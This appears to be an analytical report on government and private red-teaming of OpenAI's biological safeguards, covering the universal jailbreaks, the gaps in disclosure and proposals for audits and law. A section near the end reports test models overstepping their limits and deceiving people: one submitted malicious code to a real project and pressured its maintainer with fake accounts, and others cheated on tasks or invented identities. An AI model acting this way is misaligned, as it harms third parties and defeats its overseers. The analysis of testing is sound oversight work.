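Safeguards are meant to make an attack take longer, so that some people give up. Suppose a project needs 60 answers, and someone with an unprotected model can use two a day. He finishes in 30 days. If safeguards add a day per answer, he needs 90. Out of 100 people who begin, perhaps 40 would persist for 30 days but only five for 90. If they can find a universal jailbreak in ten days, the project takes 40 days, and perhaps 30 people finish. The developer combines such figures with the chance that a finished attempt succeeds and the harm it would do, then compares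 the result with a limit chosen beforehand.

The inputs are very uncertain. Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy model and advise caution when the conclusion depends on its details. The model also suits novices better than experts. Experts may need so few answers that the added time doesn't matter, so a full assessment would need a different argument for them.

Even a rough risk model can help with a decision like the one OpenAI faced on 7 August, when it launched GPT-5 while still patching a known full bypass. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made all safeguards useless. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to cross the limit because people needed time to complete their projects. A developer who could repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month would therefore stay below the limit.

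By this reasoning, launching GPT-5 could have been a sound decision. UK AISI had no reason to share the jailbreak with attackers, and someone who found it independently on launch day would still have needed weeks to use it. But the decision was sound only if OpenAI finished the patch quickly and a similar attack was hard to find.

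## Publishing the results: what was disclosed and who could check it

OpenAI knows when it finished patching that jailbreak, and UK AISI may know too, but neither has published the date or the result of any later attempt to use the attack. Most of what outsiders would need to judge the 2025 tests is also unpublished.

### The public documents

The official record from the months of the tests and just after them consists of five documents.

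| Date in 2025 | Author and document | What it contains on the biological tests |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent system card | One paragraph: the testers' access, four rounds of testing, seven universal attacks, all patched |
| 7 August | OpenAI, GPT-5 system card | Two short paragraphs: the access, several jailbreaks of the model's refusals, one full bypass |
| 12 September | OpenAI, blog post | The longest account: the kinds of access, the way the teams worked, the types of repair, and UK AISI's opinion of the result |
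| 13 September | AI Security Institute, blog post | The purpose of the work and the value of deep access, but no findings |
| 25 September | NIST, statement | Nothing specific to biology |

The passages in the two system cards are about 200 words each, and UK AISI's post is about as short. The post describes the team and welcomes the companies' accounts. Like NIST's statement, it refers readers to the companies' websites for those accounts, so readers who start with either government are sent to OpenAI's own description of the testing.

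UK AISI staff have mentioned the tests since then. Davies named ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 in his talk, but gave attack times only for models he did not name. He also said outsiders struggle to follow the state of jailbreaking because system cards, academic papers and posts on Twitter suggest different conclusions. Beaumont (2025), the institute's director, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that its biosecurity red-teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed "dozens of vulnerabilities", including new universal jailbreak paths. This is the closest the institute has come to publishing a count. It is consistent with OpenAI's "more than a dozen" reports, but it combines two companies, so it cannot confirm the figure for either.

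### A favourable opinion in the company's words

The most reassuring statement about the tests is that UK AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. OpenAI paraphrased this opinion and didn't quote anyone from the institute. In the next sentence, OpenAI wrote that late attacks required sophisticated techniques and many flags, but didn't make clear whether this was UK AISI's judgment or its own.

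OpenAI said that the government testers considered its safeguards much better than before. That may well be true, but readers would learn more from the testers' own report.

OpenAI probably described UK AISI's opinion accurately. UK AISI directed readers to the post and could have objected to a false statement, and OpenAI would have risked losing its cooperation by misquoting it. Readers are less protected against omissions. If UK AISI had also thought that a patient expert could still get past the safeguards, OpenAI could have left that out without writing anything untrue. "Substantially strengthened" also compares the safeguards only with their earlier state, so it would fit a system that took ten minutes to break in May and two hours in August.

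UK AISI has published its own test results for OpenAI's models, including results for o1 with its American counterpart in 2024. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports how those models performed in attacks on a simulated company network. The institute noted that it tested them with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not describe the public product. As of late October 2026, UK AISI had not posted results from the 2025 biological tests on its blog.

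The difference may arise because an account of a biological jailbreak might help someone defeat a filter, while a score on a practice network, which measures what a model can do, would not. OpenAI's unpublished agreement with the institute may also limit what the institute can publish.

### What OpenAI kept back

OpenAI did not describe the universal attacks, an omission that is easy to defend. It also did not report how serious each attack was, how long UK AISI took to find it, or whether it still worked when retested after the fix.

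Without severity ratings, the figure of "more than a dozen" reports is very hard to interpret. All of them could describe attacks that defeated every layer and produced excellent answers, or one could describe such an attack and the rest minor faults.

OpenAI also did not publish the Safeguards Report, the internal report on which the Safety Advisory Group relied. OpenAI wrote that the report includes details unsuitable for disclosure, "such as information potentially useful to attackers". The words "such as" suggest that OpenAI had other reasons too, perhaps commercial ones. Outsiders can therefore assess only a summary of the case for release, and they don't know how much of the evidence the summary omits.

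UK AISI may not have seen the full report either. Anthropic listed safeguards reports among the documents it gave its government testers, but OpenAI did not mention its own report when describing the access it provided. If UK AISI never read the report, it tested the filters thoroughly but did not check the argument OpenAI based on the results. An outside reader could have asked, for example, whether the Safety Advisory Group knew how many of the patches UK AISI had retested.

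### What secrecy protects

OpenAI said in the agent's system card that it was withholding details of prompt injection attacks to avoid "providing a roadmap for future attackers". It did not repeat this reason in its paragraph on the biological attacks, but the reason applies more strongly there because the possible harm is much greater.

Waiting for a patch would not make an attack safe to publish. A close variant may still work, and an old attack may succeed against a new product, as attacks on o3 did against ChatGPT agent. An attack that OpenAI had fully blocked might also work on a competitor's weaker system. Davies said his team needed about 30 minutes to jailbreak some providers' latest models and about five hours for others.

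Whether to publish general descriptions of attacks is harder to decide. On the same day as OpenAI's September post, Anthropic published the broad types of attack that government testers had used on its filters. It presumably judged that this would reveal little of use to attackers. Attackers can still learn from such a list which approaches have worked before, which gives them a starting point.

Publishing numbers reveals much less, and OpenAI has published many, including the hours its contractors and FAR.AI spent on GPT-5, but not the hours UK AISI spent. If private testers' hours are safe to publish, it is hard to see why government testers' hours would not be. UK AISI itself has published attack times for unnamed systems, and an attack time for the cyber safeguards of a named product, GPT-5.5, is also public.

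Publishing how few hours testers needed to break a named product's safeguards might encourage people to attack it, but OpenAI could wait to publish the figure until it had fixed the flaw. OpenAI also disclosed on launch day that GPT-5 had an unpatched full bypass, which seems at least as likely to encourage attackers as a number of hours.

Severity classes would be safe to publish for the same reason, since they describe what an attack achieved, not how it worked. OpenAI could have put attacks that pass only some layers in the lowest class, attacks that pass every layer but produce poor answers in the middle class, and universal jailbreaks that produce good answers in the highest. An entry might read: "Highest class. Found after 60 hours. Reported 10 June, patched 24 June. UK AISI retried it 50 times on the new version and it failed each time." These details are invented, but entries like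 this for all seven attacks on ChatGPT agent would fit on one page. Readers could see whether attacks were getting harder to find, how long repairs took, and who had checked the repairs, while attackers would learn almost nothing about how to build an attack.

### A press account checked against the system card

On 18 July 2025, the day after ChatGPT agent launched, VentureBeat published a long article about the agent's red-teaming. The article relies heavily on the system card but differs from it on many points.

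| VentureBeat's account | What OpenAI wrote in the system card |
|---|---|
| A red team of 16 researchers had 40 hours to test the agent | The 16 took part in OpenAI's own biology campaign. The 40 hours were FAR.AI's |
| This red team discovered seven universal exploits | The seven attacks came from the government testing |
| The 16 submitted 110 attacks, including prompt injections | They made 179 submissions, 110 of which they thought unsafe, in a campaign about biology. Other organizations tested prompt injection |
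| UK AISI saw the agent's internal reasoning | UK AISI saw the reasoning of the monitors that check the agent |
| OpenAI resolved 16 critical vulnerabilities | OpenAI either patched each of 16 submissions or decided that its policy allowed the content |
| A new system patches flaws within hours | OpenAI gave no repair time |
| Red-team findings led to the High designation in biology | Gains in capability over earlier models led to it |

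VentureBeat contradicts itself about the seven attacks by later crediting UK AISI with finding them. It also reports that OpenAI began monitoring all traffic because monitoring only a sample had missed critical attacks. The system card does not include this account.

The article's figures on prompt injection are more misleading. VentureBeat presents three scores as improvements made after the red team's discoveries: from 82% to 95% for ignoring irrelevant instructions, and from 75% to 78% and from 58% to 67% for resisting two kinds of data theft. In the card, the lower figures are for an older product, Operator running on GPT-4o, not an earlier version of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI also listed Operator running on o3, which scored 89%, 80% and 75%. ChatGPT agent scored six points higher than that version on the first test but two and eight points lower on the others. VentureBeat left out the o3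 results, so its readers would think the agent had improved on all three tests.

OpenAI is not to blame for that mistake, since its table had the correct figures. OpenAI's limited disclosure better explains the confusion about who did what. Its one paragraph on the government tests left unclear which institute had found the seven attacks, and omitted how many hours UK AISI spent and what the attacks achieved. A reporter in a hurry could easily attribute FAR.AI's 40 hours to the wrong team, or assume that the seven attacks involved hijacked web pages and stolen files.

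In July, a careful reporter also had nothing to compare the system card with. UK AISI first posted about the work eight weeks later, and the post contained no numbers. Several of these errors would have been much less likely if the institute had published its own dates, hours and findings.

### A tester that publishes its own report

SecureBio tested ChatGPT agent in 2025, and OpenAI published the results in its system card. SecureBio now also publishes its own reports. In its report on GPT-5.5, it wrote that it had access from 2 to 9 April 2026 and that OpenAI had switched off biological filtering in the API for the whole assessment.

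The latest example is SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on 2 December. SecureBio received access to the model on 26 October, gave OpenAI preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model four days later. SecureBio tested versions with all the safeguards that users would get, versions with the biological filters off, and one with neither the filters nor the model's own safeguards.

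Its most important finding concerned DNA screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check requests for dangerous sequences. One of SecureBio's tests measures whether a model will help someone evade those checks. Earlier pre-release models with the filters off had refused every request in this test because of their training alone, but the first such version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. It sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, but SecureBio pointed out that a user might be able to apply the same help to a dangerous sequence.

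After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all the requests with the filters off. The versions with full safeguards had blocked every request throughout, so the weakness was in the model's own refusals, and the filters blocked what the model did not refuse. SecureBio argued that the model's refusals still matter, because a jailbreak may defeat the filters and OpenAI may turn them off for trusted customers.

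Readers can follow this weakness from discovery to retest, with a figure for each version, and the tester that found it also checked the fix.

SecureBio has also published rules for its reports. In *SecureBio's Principles and Practices for Model Assessment*, it promises to control its own analysis and write-up, disclose any funding from the developer and publish corrections. Developers see a report before publication and may point out confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings. If SecureBio redacts something, it says whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions. It seems willing to publish results that a developer might dislike. For example, SecureBio reported that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, and that the best models refuse more than 90%.

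A report in this format would have dated each round of the 2025 tests, showing whether OpenAI had already patched the o3 system when the seven attacks worked on ChatGPT agent. It would also have listed the configurations tested, showing which attacks UK AISI had tried with every protection on. The institute could have stated its opinion of the safeguards, and any reservations, in its own words.

Version details can change what a result means. While SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent in 2025, the product's behavior apparently changed. It began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of running long series of searches, and it scored below o3 on some laboratory questions. OpenAI reported this in the system card. Without that note, readers might have concluded that the agent knew less practical biology than o3. If anything similar happened during UK AISI's tests, nobody has reported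 it.

UK AISI's results would be harder to summarize than SecureBio's, because UK AISI kept inventing new attacks while SecureBio counted refusals on a fixed set of requests. But OpenAI had supplied specific queries for the tests of ChatGPT agent, so UK AISI could have reported what share of them the model answered under each attack, before and after the patch.

Readers still have to take much of SecureBio's report on trust because few people could repeat the work. SecureBio keeps hazardous test material private, for good reason, and the public cannot use the versions with safeguards removed. The perfect score after the update applies to only one benchmark. OpenAI produced the update within a week of the preliminary findings, and the update may have fixed the general weakness or little more than the kind of request in that benchmark. SecureBio forbids developers to train on its tests and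 keeps some questions entirely to itself, which makes a narrow fix easier to detect.

The refusal test is also weaker evidence than UK AISI's attacks would be of whether a skilled, determined person could get past the safeguards. Readers have to assume that the model OpenAI released on 17 November behaved like the candidates SecureBio had tested. The public report came out 15 days after the launch, too late for the earliest users to consult before trying the model. SecureBio controls what it writes, but OpenAI decides whether SecureBio gets early access to the next model, and to which versions.

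## Repeating the tests on later models, and who can stop them

OpenAI argued in September 2025 that continuing work with the institutes finds more than a one-off test before a launch does. It has since released several more capable models, and their system cards support the claim for cybersecurity. The cards provide little evidence either way for biology, because the safeguards sections of those for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra do not mention a government test of the biological safeguards.

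### What the institutes tested after GPT-5

| Model (2026) | CAISI's reported tests | UK AISI's reported tests | Who tested the biological safeguards | Government retest of the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April) | Biological and cyber capabilities | Cyber capabilities and cyber safeguards | Red-teamers whom OpenAI did not name | Attempted for cyber, but a configuration problem prevented it |
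| GPT-5.6 (July) | None on biology or cyber | Cyber capabilities, cyber safeguards and the model's own conduct | SecureBio and four private organizations | Several rounds for cyber, with no result for the final fixes |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | None on biology or cyber | The model's own conduct and, in a later report, cyber capabilities | SecureBio and four private organizations | None reported |
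| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | Not known | Cyber capabilities | SecureBio | Not known |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) contains the clearest statement about CAISI's biological work. CAISI received a version of the model close to the one OpenAI launched and another with fewer refusals. CAISI and other parts of the US government tested whether these versions could help biology experts in hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security. The tests did not indicate a "broad increase" in such capabilities over the helpful-only version of GPT-5. That wording does not rule out a gain in some narrow area, and OpenAI gave no scores.

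CAISI needed results from a helpful-only version of GPT-5 to make this comparison. In 2025, OpenAI did not mention giving CAISI such a version. CAISI may have obtained the results that year or only when it tested GPT-5.5.

CAISI measured what GPT-5.5 could do, while OpenAI used expert red-teamers to test the biological safeguards. OpenAI supplied some of their questions and scoring guides, but experts wrote other scoring guides themselves, which makes it a little more likely that they would notice a danger OpenAI had overlooked. With sustained effort, the red-teamers got past the model's refusals, but the reasoning monitor then identified the important jailbreaks. The monitor had also identified most of the GPT-5 jailbreaks that UK AISI reported, until one got past it too.

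UK AISI's published work on OpenAI's safeguards has moved to cybersecurity. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave the institute the exact wording of its policy, the monitor's chain of thought, and live feedback on how the classifiers labeled each message. UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing.

A one-off test would have ended once OpenAI patched the first jailbreak, without revealing that UK AISI could break the patched system again. In that sense OpenAI's claim holds up well. But the jailbreaks did not become noticeably harder to find. UK AISI needed six hours for GPT-5.5 and often only hours for GPT-5.6, even though OpenAI said the newer model's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity. The comparison is rough because UK AISI's testers were also gaining experience.

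OpenAI wrote that UK AISI had found the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks "in the cyber domain", but did not mention biology. If UK AISI had tried and failed to break the biological safeguards, OpenAI would have had good reason to say so, so the institute probably did not test them in depth. Cybersecurity may have looked more urgent. On OpenAI's own difficult examples, GPT-5.6's combined filters caught 94.8% of the biological material they should have flagged, but only 80.6% of the cyber material.

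Government testing of GPT-6 Astra looks even more limited, although Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level (above High) in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports UK AISI's work on whether a person or program reading Astra's reasoning could catch it misbehaving. UK AISI had limited time and could not complete the tests in which the model acts as an agent. The card's sections on biology, cybersecurity and safeguards list only private outside testers.

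Four private organizations looked for jailbreaks in Astra and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a severe one, which had to obtain forbidden help without making the model much less capable. OpenAI described how it measured the loss of capability for cyber attacks but not for biological ones. The testers may also have seen less than the private testers of GPT-5.6 did in July, who could read the monitor's chain of thought. For Astra, OpenAI mentioned only feedback on which stages had blocked an attempt.

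Their result is good news about Astra, but it does not show that UK AISI would have failed too. In 2025, UK AISI got further against GPT-5's safeguards than the private testers. The best check on Astra's safeguards would have been to have UK AISI test them, since it had beaten the previous ones.

For GPT-6.2 Astra, UK AISI published a cyber test run with the cyber safeguards disabled. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, picked out several new biological tests from OpenAI's card. In one, also a capability test, two experts in pandemic science used short, open-ended prompts to try to draw out sensitive ideas about new biological threats from a version without safeguards. They concluded that the model struggled to combine known concepts into novel threats. Turner did not mention any government testing, but he covered only the parts that interested him, so the card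 may contain more.

One of the institutes may have tested the biological safeguards of all four models without OpenAI reporting it. UK AISI has worked with the company for so long that some of its work may no longer belong in any one model's system card. But the public now has less information about government tests of these safeguards than it had in 2025, when OpenAI at least published the number of jailbreaks.

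### Why the 2025 results do not carry over

GPT-5.5 launched with the biological safeguards that OpenAI had described for GPT-5, so UK AISI's work from 2025 was still relevant. OpenAI changed the system more substantially with GPT-5.6 by adding activation classifiers, which monitor patterns in the model's internal computations as it writes. If they detect signs that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it.

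Activation classifiers could help against disguised requests. An attacker who gets a model to write in code may fool a filter that reads the text, but the model still has to process the biology internally, where a classifier might detect it. Test results carry over less well from one model to another, though, because activation patterns differ between models and OpenAI trains and tunes the classifiers separately for each one. ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 shared their filters, so a test of one gave some information about the other, but a test of GPT-5.6's activation classifiers gives much less information about Astra's.

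The models' own refusals have also changed a great deal. OpenAI used attacker models to write a fixed set of prompts designed to jailbreak its earlier models, then tried them with the production safeguards off. These are the results for high-risk biology:

| Model | Share of attacks refused |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.3% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 73.8% |

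The older models scored low partly because OpenAI designed the prompts to beat earlier models. Astra's high score could also be misleading if training had taught it to recognize this style of attack. OpenAI reduced that risk by taking half the prompts from an attacker that it had not used to generate training data.

Even so, the differences within the GPT-6 family are large. Luna let through about 26% of the attacks and Astra about 3%, so the filters would have to stop almost ten times as many attacks on Luna as on Astra. Testing only the most capable model in a family could miss the one that is easiest to jailbreak. Luna is less capable in biology, though, which offsets some of the danger.

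OpenAI does retest old attacks itself. Before launching Astra, it retried historical jailbreaks and found that the new system did not do notably worse against them. These jailbreaks may include UK AISI's attacks from 2025, in which case the institute's work is still protecting users. However, retesting old attacks cannot reveal a new attack on a new classifier.

OpenAI is also preparing for models that could help an expert create a novel pathogen, which would be Critical capability in biology. It developed scenarios for such threats, consulted outside experts, and held a two-day workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders. It did not report whether either institute took part. Governments hold secret information about weapons that could show whether the scenarios are realistic, so checking them seems a better use of governments' time than repeating tests that private organizations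 can do.

### The dispute over who tests first

The US government has influenced OpenAI's launches without any public legal power to stop them. In June 2026, the company showed officials the capabilities of its GPT-5.6 models and its plans for them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says the company began with a limited preview "at their request". Only a small group of trusted partners had access, and OpenAI told the government who they were. The preview began on 26 June, and the models were broadly available by 9 July.

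Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American officials had reviewed them. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its position.

OpenAI had released Astra three weeks before the first report, which suggests one possible motive. The company considered the model able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. Officials who see such a model as a strategic asset may not want a foreign government, even a close ally, to examine it first. There is also a reasonable argument for an American review, since the companies are American and US agencies may know of dangers that British testers do not.

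Even a short wait could damage the testing. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before its launch. If UK AISI had been on the same schedule and waited 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports, it would have had five days left. That might be enough to find a jailbreak, but probably not for OpenAI to repair the system and UK AISI to attack it again. In 2025, each round of testing and repair for ChatGPT agent averaged at most about three weeks.

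UK AISI could have used some of the wait to attack new safeguards on an older model, as it did with o3 in 2025. This works less well now that some classifiers are specific to each model. OpenAI could also have delayed its launch until UK AISI had finished, but no publicly known rule or agreement requires it to.

The dispute exposed a weakness in the case for continuing collaboration. Testers who stay with a system for months become better at breaking it, but an interruption then does more damage, and the company cannot quickly replace them. UK AISI needs OpenAI's consent to test an unreleased model. In practice, it also needs the American government not to object, because OpenAI has strong reasons to stay on good terms with Washington. The White House reversed its position in less than three weeks, restoring the earlier arrangement, but it could change its position again.

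An American review would also have served the public less well than a British one. CAISI's successor has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press, while UK AISI still publishes some of its results. If the American office alone had tested a model before launch, the public might have learned nothing about the findings unless OpenAI chose to report them.

### When a test escapes

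UK AISI had also given companies a reason to be careful about access. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes a UK AISI cyber test in the summer of 2026 in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and left it connected to the internet. UK AISI said that no harm resulted. It paused testing and announced on 1 October that it was restarting, so the pause overlapped with the dispute over American review.

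An earlier, smaller warning came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which tried to cheat in 12% of samples while UK AISI was testing it on cyber tasks, OpenAI reported in July. On one impossible task, it ran code on an external service and set off a security alert at the institute. GPT-6 Astra later behaved much like Mythos 5, but in a simulation. According to UK AISI's findings, quoted by Notebookcheck, Astra wrote malicious code for a project outside its task and invented identities to deceive the developers.

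The pause, which resulted from an accident with another company's model, may explain why UK AISI could not finish its agent tests of Astra before the September launch, though the only reason OpenAI gave for the shallow analysis was limited time.

Tests of biological safeguards carry a different risk, which is that someone steals the model's answers, a working jailbreak or the helpful-only model. A forbidden answer given in a closed test harms nobody unless it leaks. An agent with a browser and a terminal combines the two risks, because it could send out hazardous material by mistake. Testers therefore need to contain the model as well as guard against theft.

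Companies can have accidents too. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI placed stricter controls on its own training and evaluations. UK AISI's mistake is therefore a poor reason to let only developers test their models. A better response is to agree on containment rules before handing over a model, and to apply the same rules to the developer's own staff. Other testers can also learn from the investigation that UK AISI decided to publish.

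### Auditors and binding rules

The White House has also promised outside audits of AI companies. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know what to measure.

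An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could answer many of the questions the company left open in 2025, including when it finished patching the full bypass of GPT-5, whether anyone tried the attack again, and how many flags lead to a ban. The auditor could also check whether the system OpenAI launched was the one it had tested. UK AISI could not verify the final configuration for GPT-5.5, but an auditor might have done so quickly.

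But auditors who only check records could confirm that OpenAI had followed its procedure for jailbreaks and still miss a universal jailbreak that nobody had discovered. They would need a red team to find it.

The companies will also choose and presumably pay their auditors. Financial auditing has the same problem, and the usual remedies are professional standards, liability and published opinions. If auditors report only to the company, they may improve its safeguards without giving outsiders any new evidence. SecureBio's publication rules would be a useful model, especially its refusal to let developers remove unfavorable findings.

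A law could go further by requiring companies to give testers access for a fixed period before each launch. It could also protect the testers' right to publish and let an authority delay a model whose safeguards had failed. If Britain passed such a law, UK AISI would no longer depend on OpenAI's goodwill, at least for models OpenAI wanted to sell there. An American law would more likely protect CAISI's successor, and might leave UK AISI as dependent on the company's goodwill as before.

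In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by proving in court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. GPT-5 launched with a known way past all its biological safeguards, but OpenAI could have argued that an attacker would need weeks to use it and that a patch was on the way. A court would probably not have found the risk imminent, so the bill would have made little difference to that launch.

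A narrower rule might have helped more. The law could have allowed OpenAI to launch GPT-5 but required it to finish the patch by a certain date, let UK AISI or CAISI try the attack again, and publish whether it still worked. This would have been a small burden on the company if the patch was good, and it would have given the public the result that is still missing.

The main argument against compulsory testing is that it may produce worse tests. Much of what UK AISI could do in 2025 depended on custom work by OpenAI's staff. A law can force a company to hand over a model, but it would have difficulty forcing its engineers to be helpful. A company that fears a ban may also share as little as it legally can. These are good reasons to continue the voluntary work alongside the law, and to write the law so that a company is no worse off reporting a flaw early than hiding it. The argument is weaker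 as a case against any legal minimum, because goodwill did not protect UK AISI's access from the White House.

### The AI Biosecurity Lab

Britain has since become closer to the companies it tests. In October 2026, the government announced a new biosecurity organization with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the lab will be an independent non-profit and will first work on detecting biological threats early and developing vaccines and treatments faster.

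OpenAI is offering £100 million in computing and model credits, as well as access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic is offering up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Most of the companies' contribution is not described as cash. Credits probably cost a company less than their face value, and the lab can spend them only on that company's products.

The concern is that the government backs both the lab and UK AISI, and up to two-thirds of the lab's announced support comes from two companies whose models UK AISI examines. The lab will not test safeguards, and nothing in the announcement gives the companies control over UK AISI. But if UK AISI found a serious flaw in OpenAI's biological safeguards, ministers would have to consider that a public dispute might also affect the lab. Even if ministers never asked UK AISI to soften a report, its staff would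 know about the risk to the lab.

The lab may also want looser rules than a safeguard tester would, because its scientists will probably need detailed answers about dangerous pathogens. OpenAI withholds these answers from ordinary users but already gives some of them to vetted institutions, within narrow limits. The lab's scientists could provide useful evidence that the filters block legitimate research, but the lab could also become an influential customer asking for exceptions. The government that helps fund it would then be arguing against those exceptions through UK AISI.

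The lab could still be worth having, because vaccines and early detection would help even if every safeguard on every model failed, and scientists at the lab who use these models regularly may notice dangers that a short test would miss. The Cabinet Office did not explain what would happen to the credits if a company fell out with the government. It could reduce the concern by publishing the terms that would apply and guaranteeing that companies cannot withdraw support because of UK AISI's findings.
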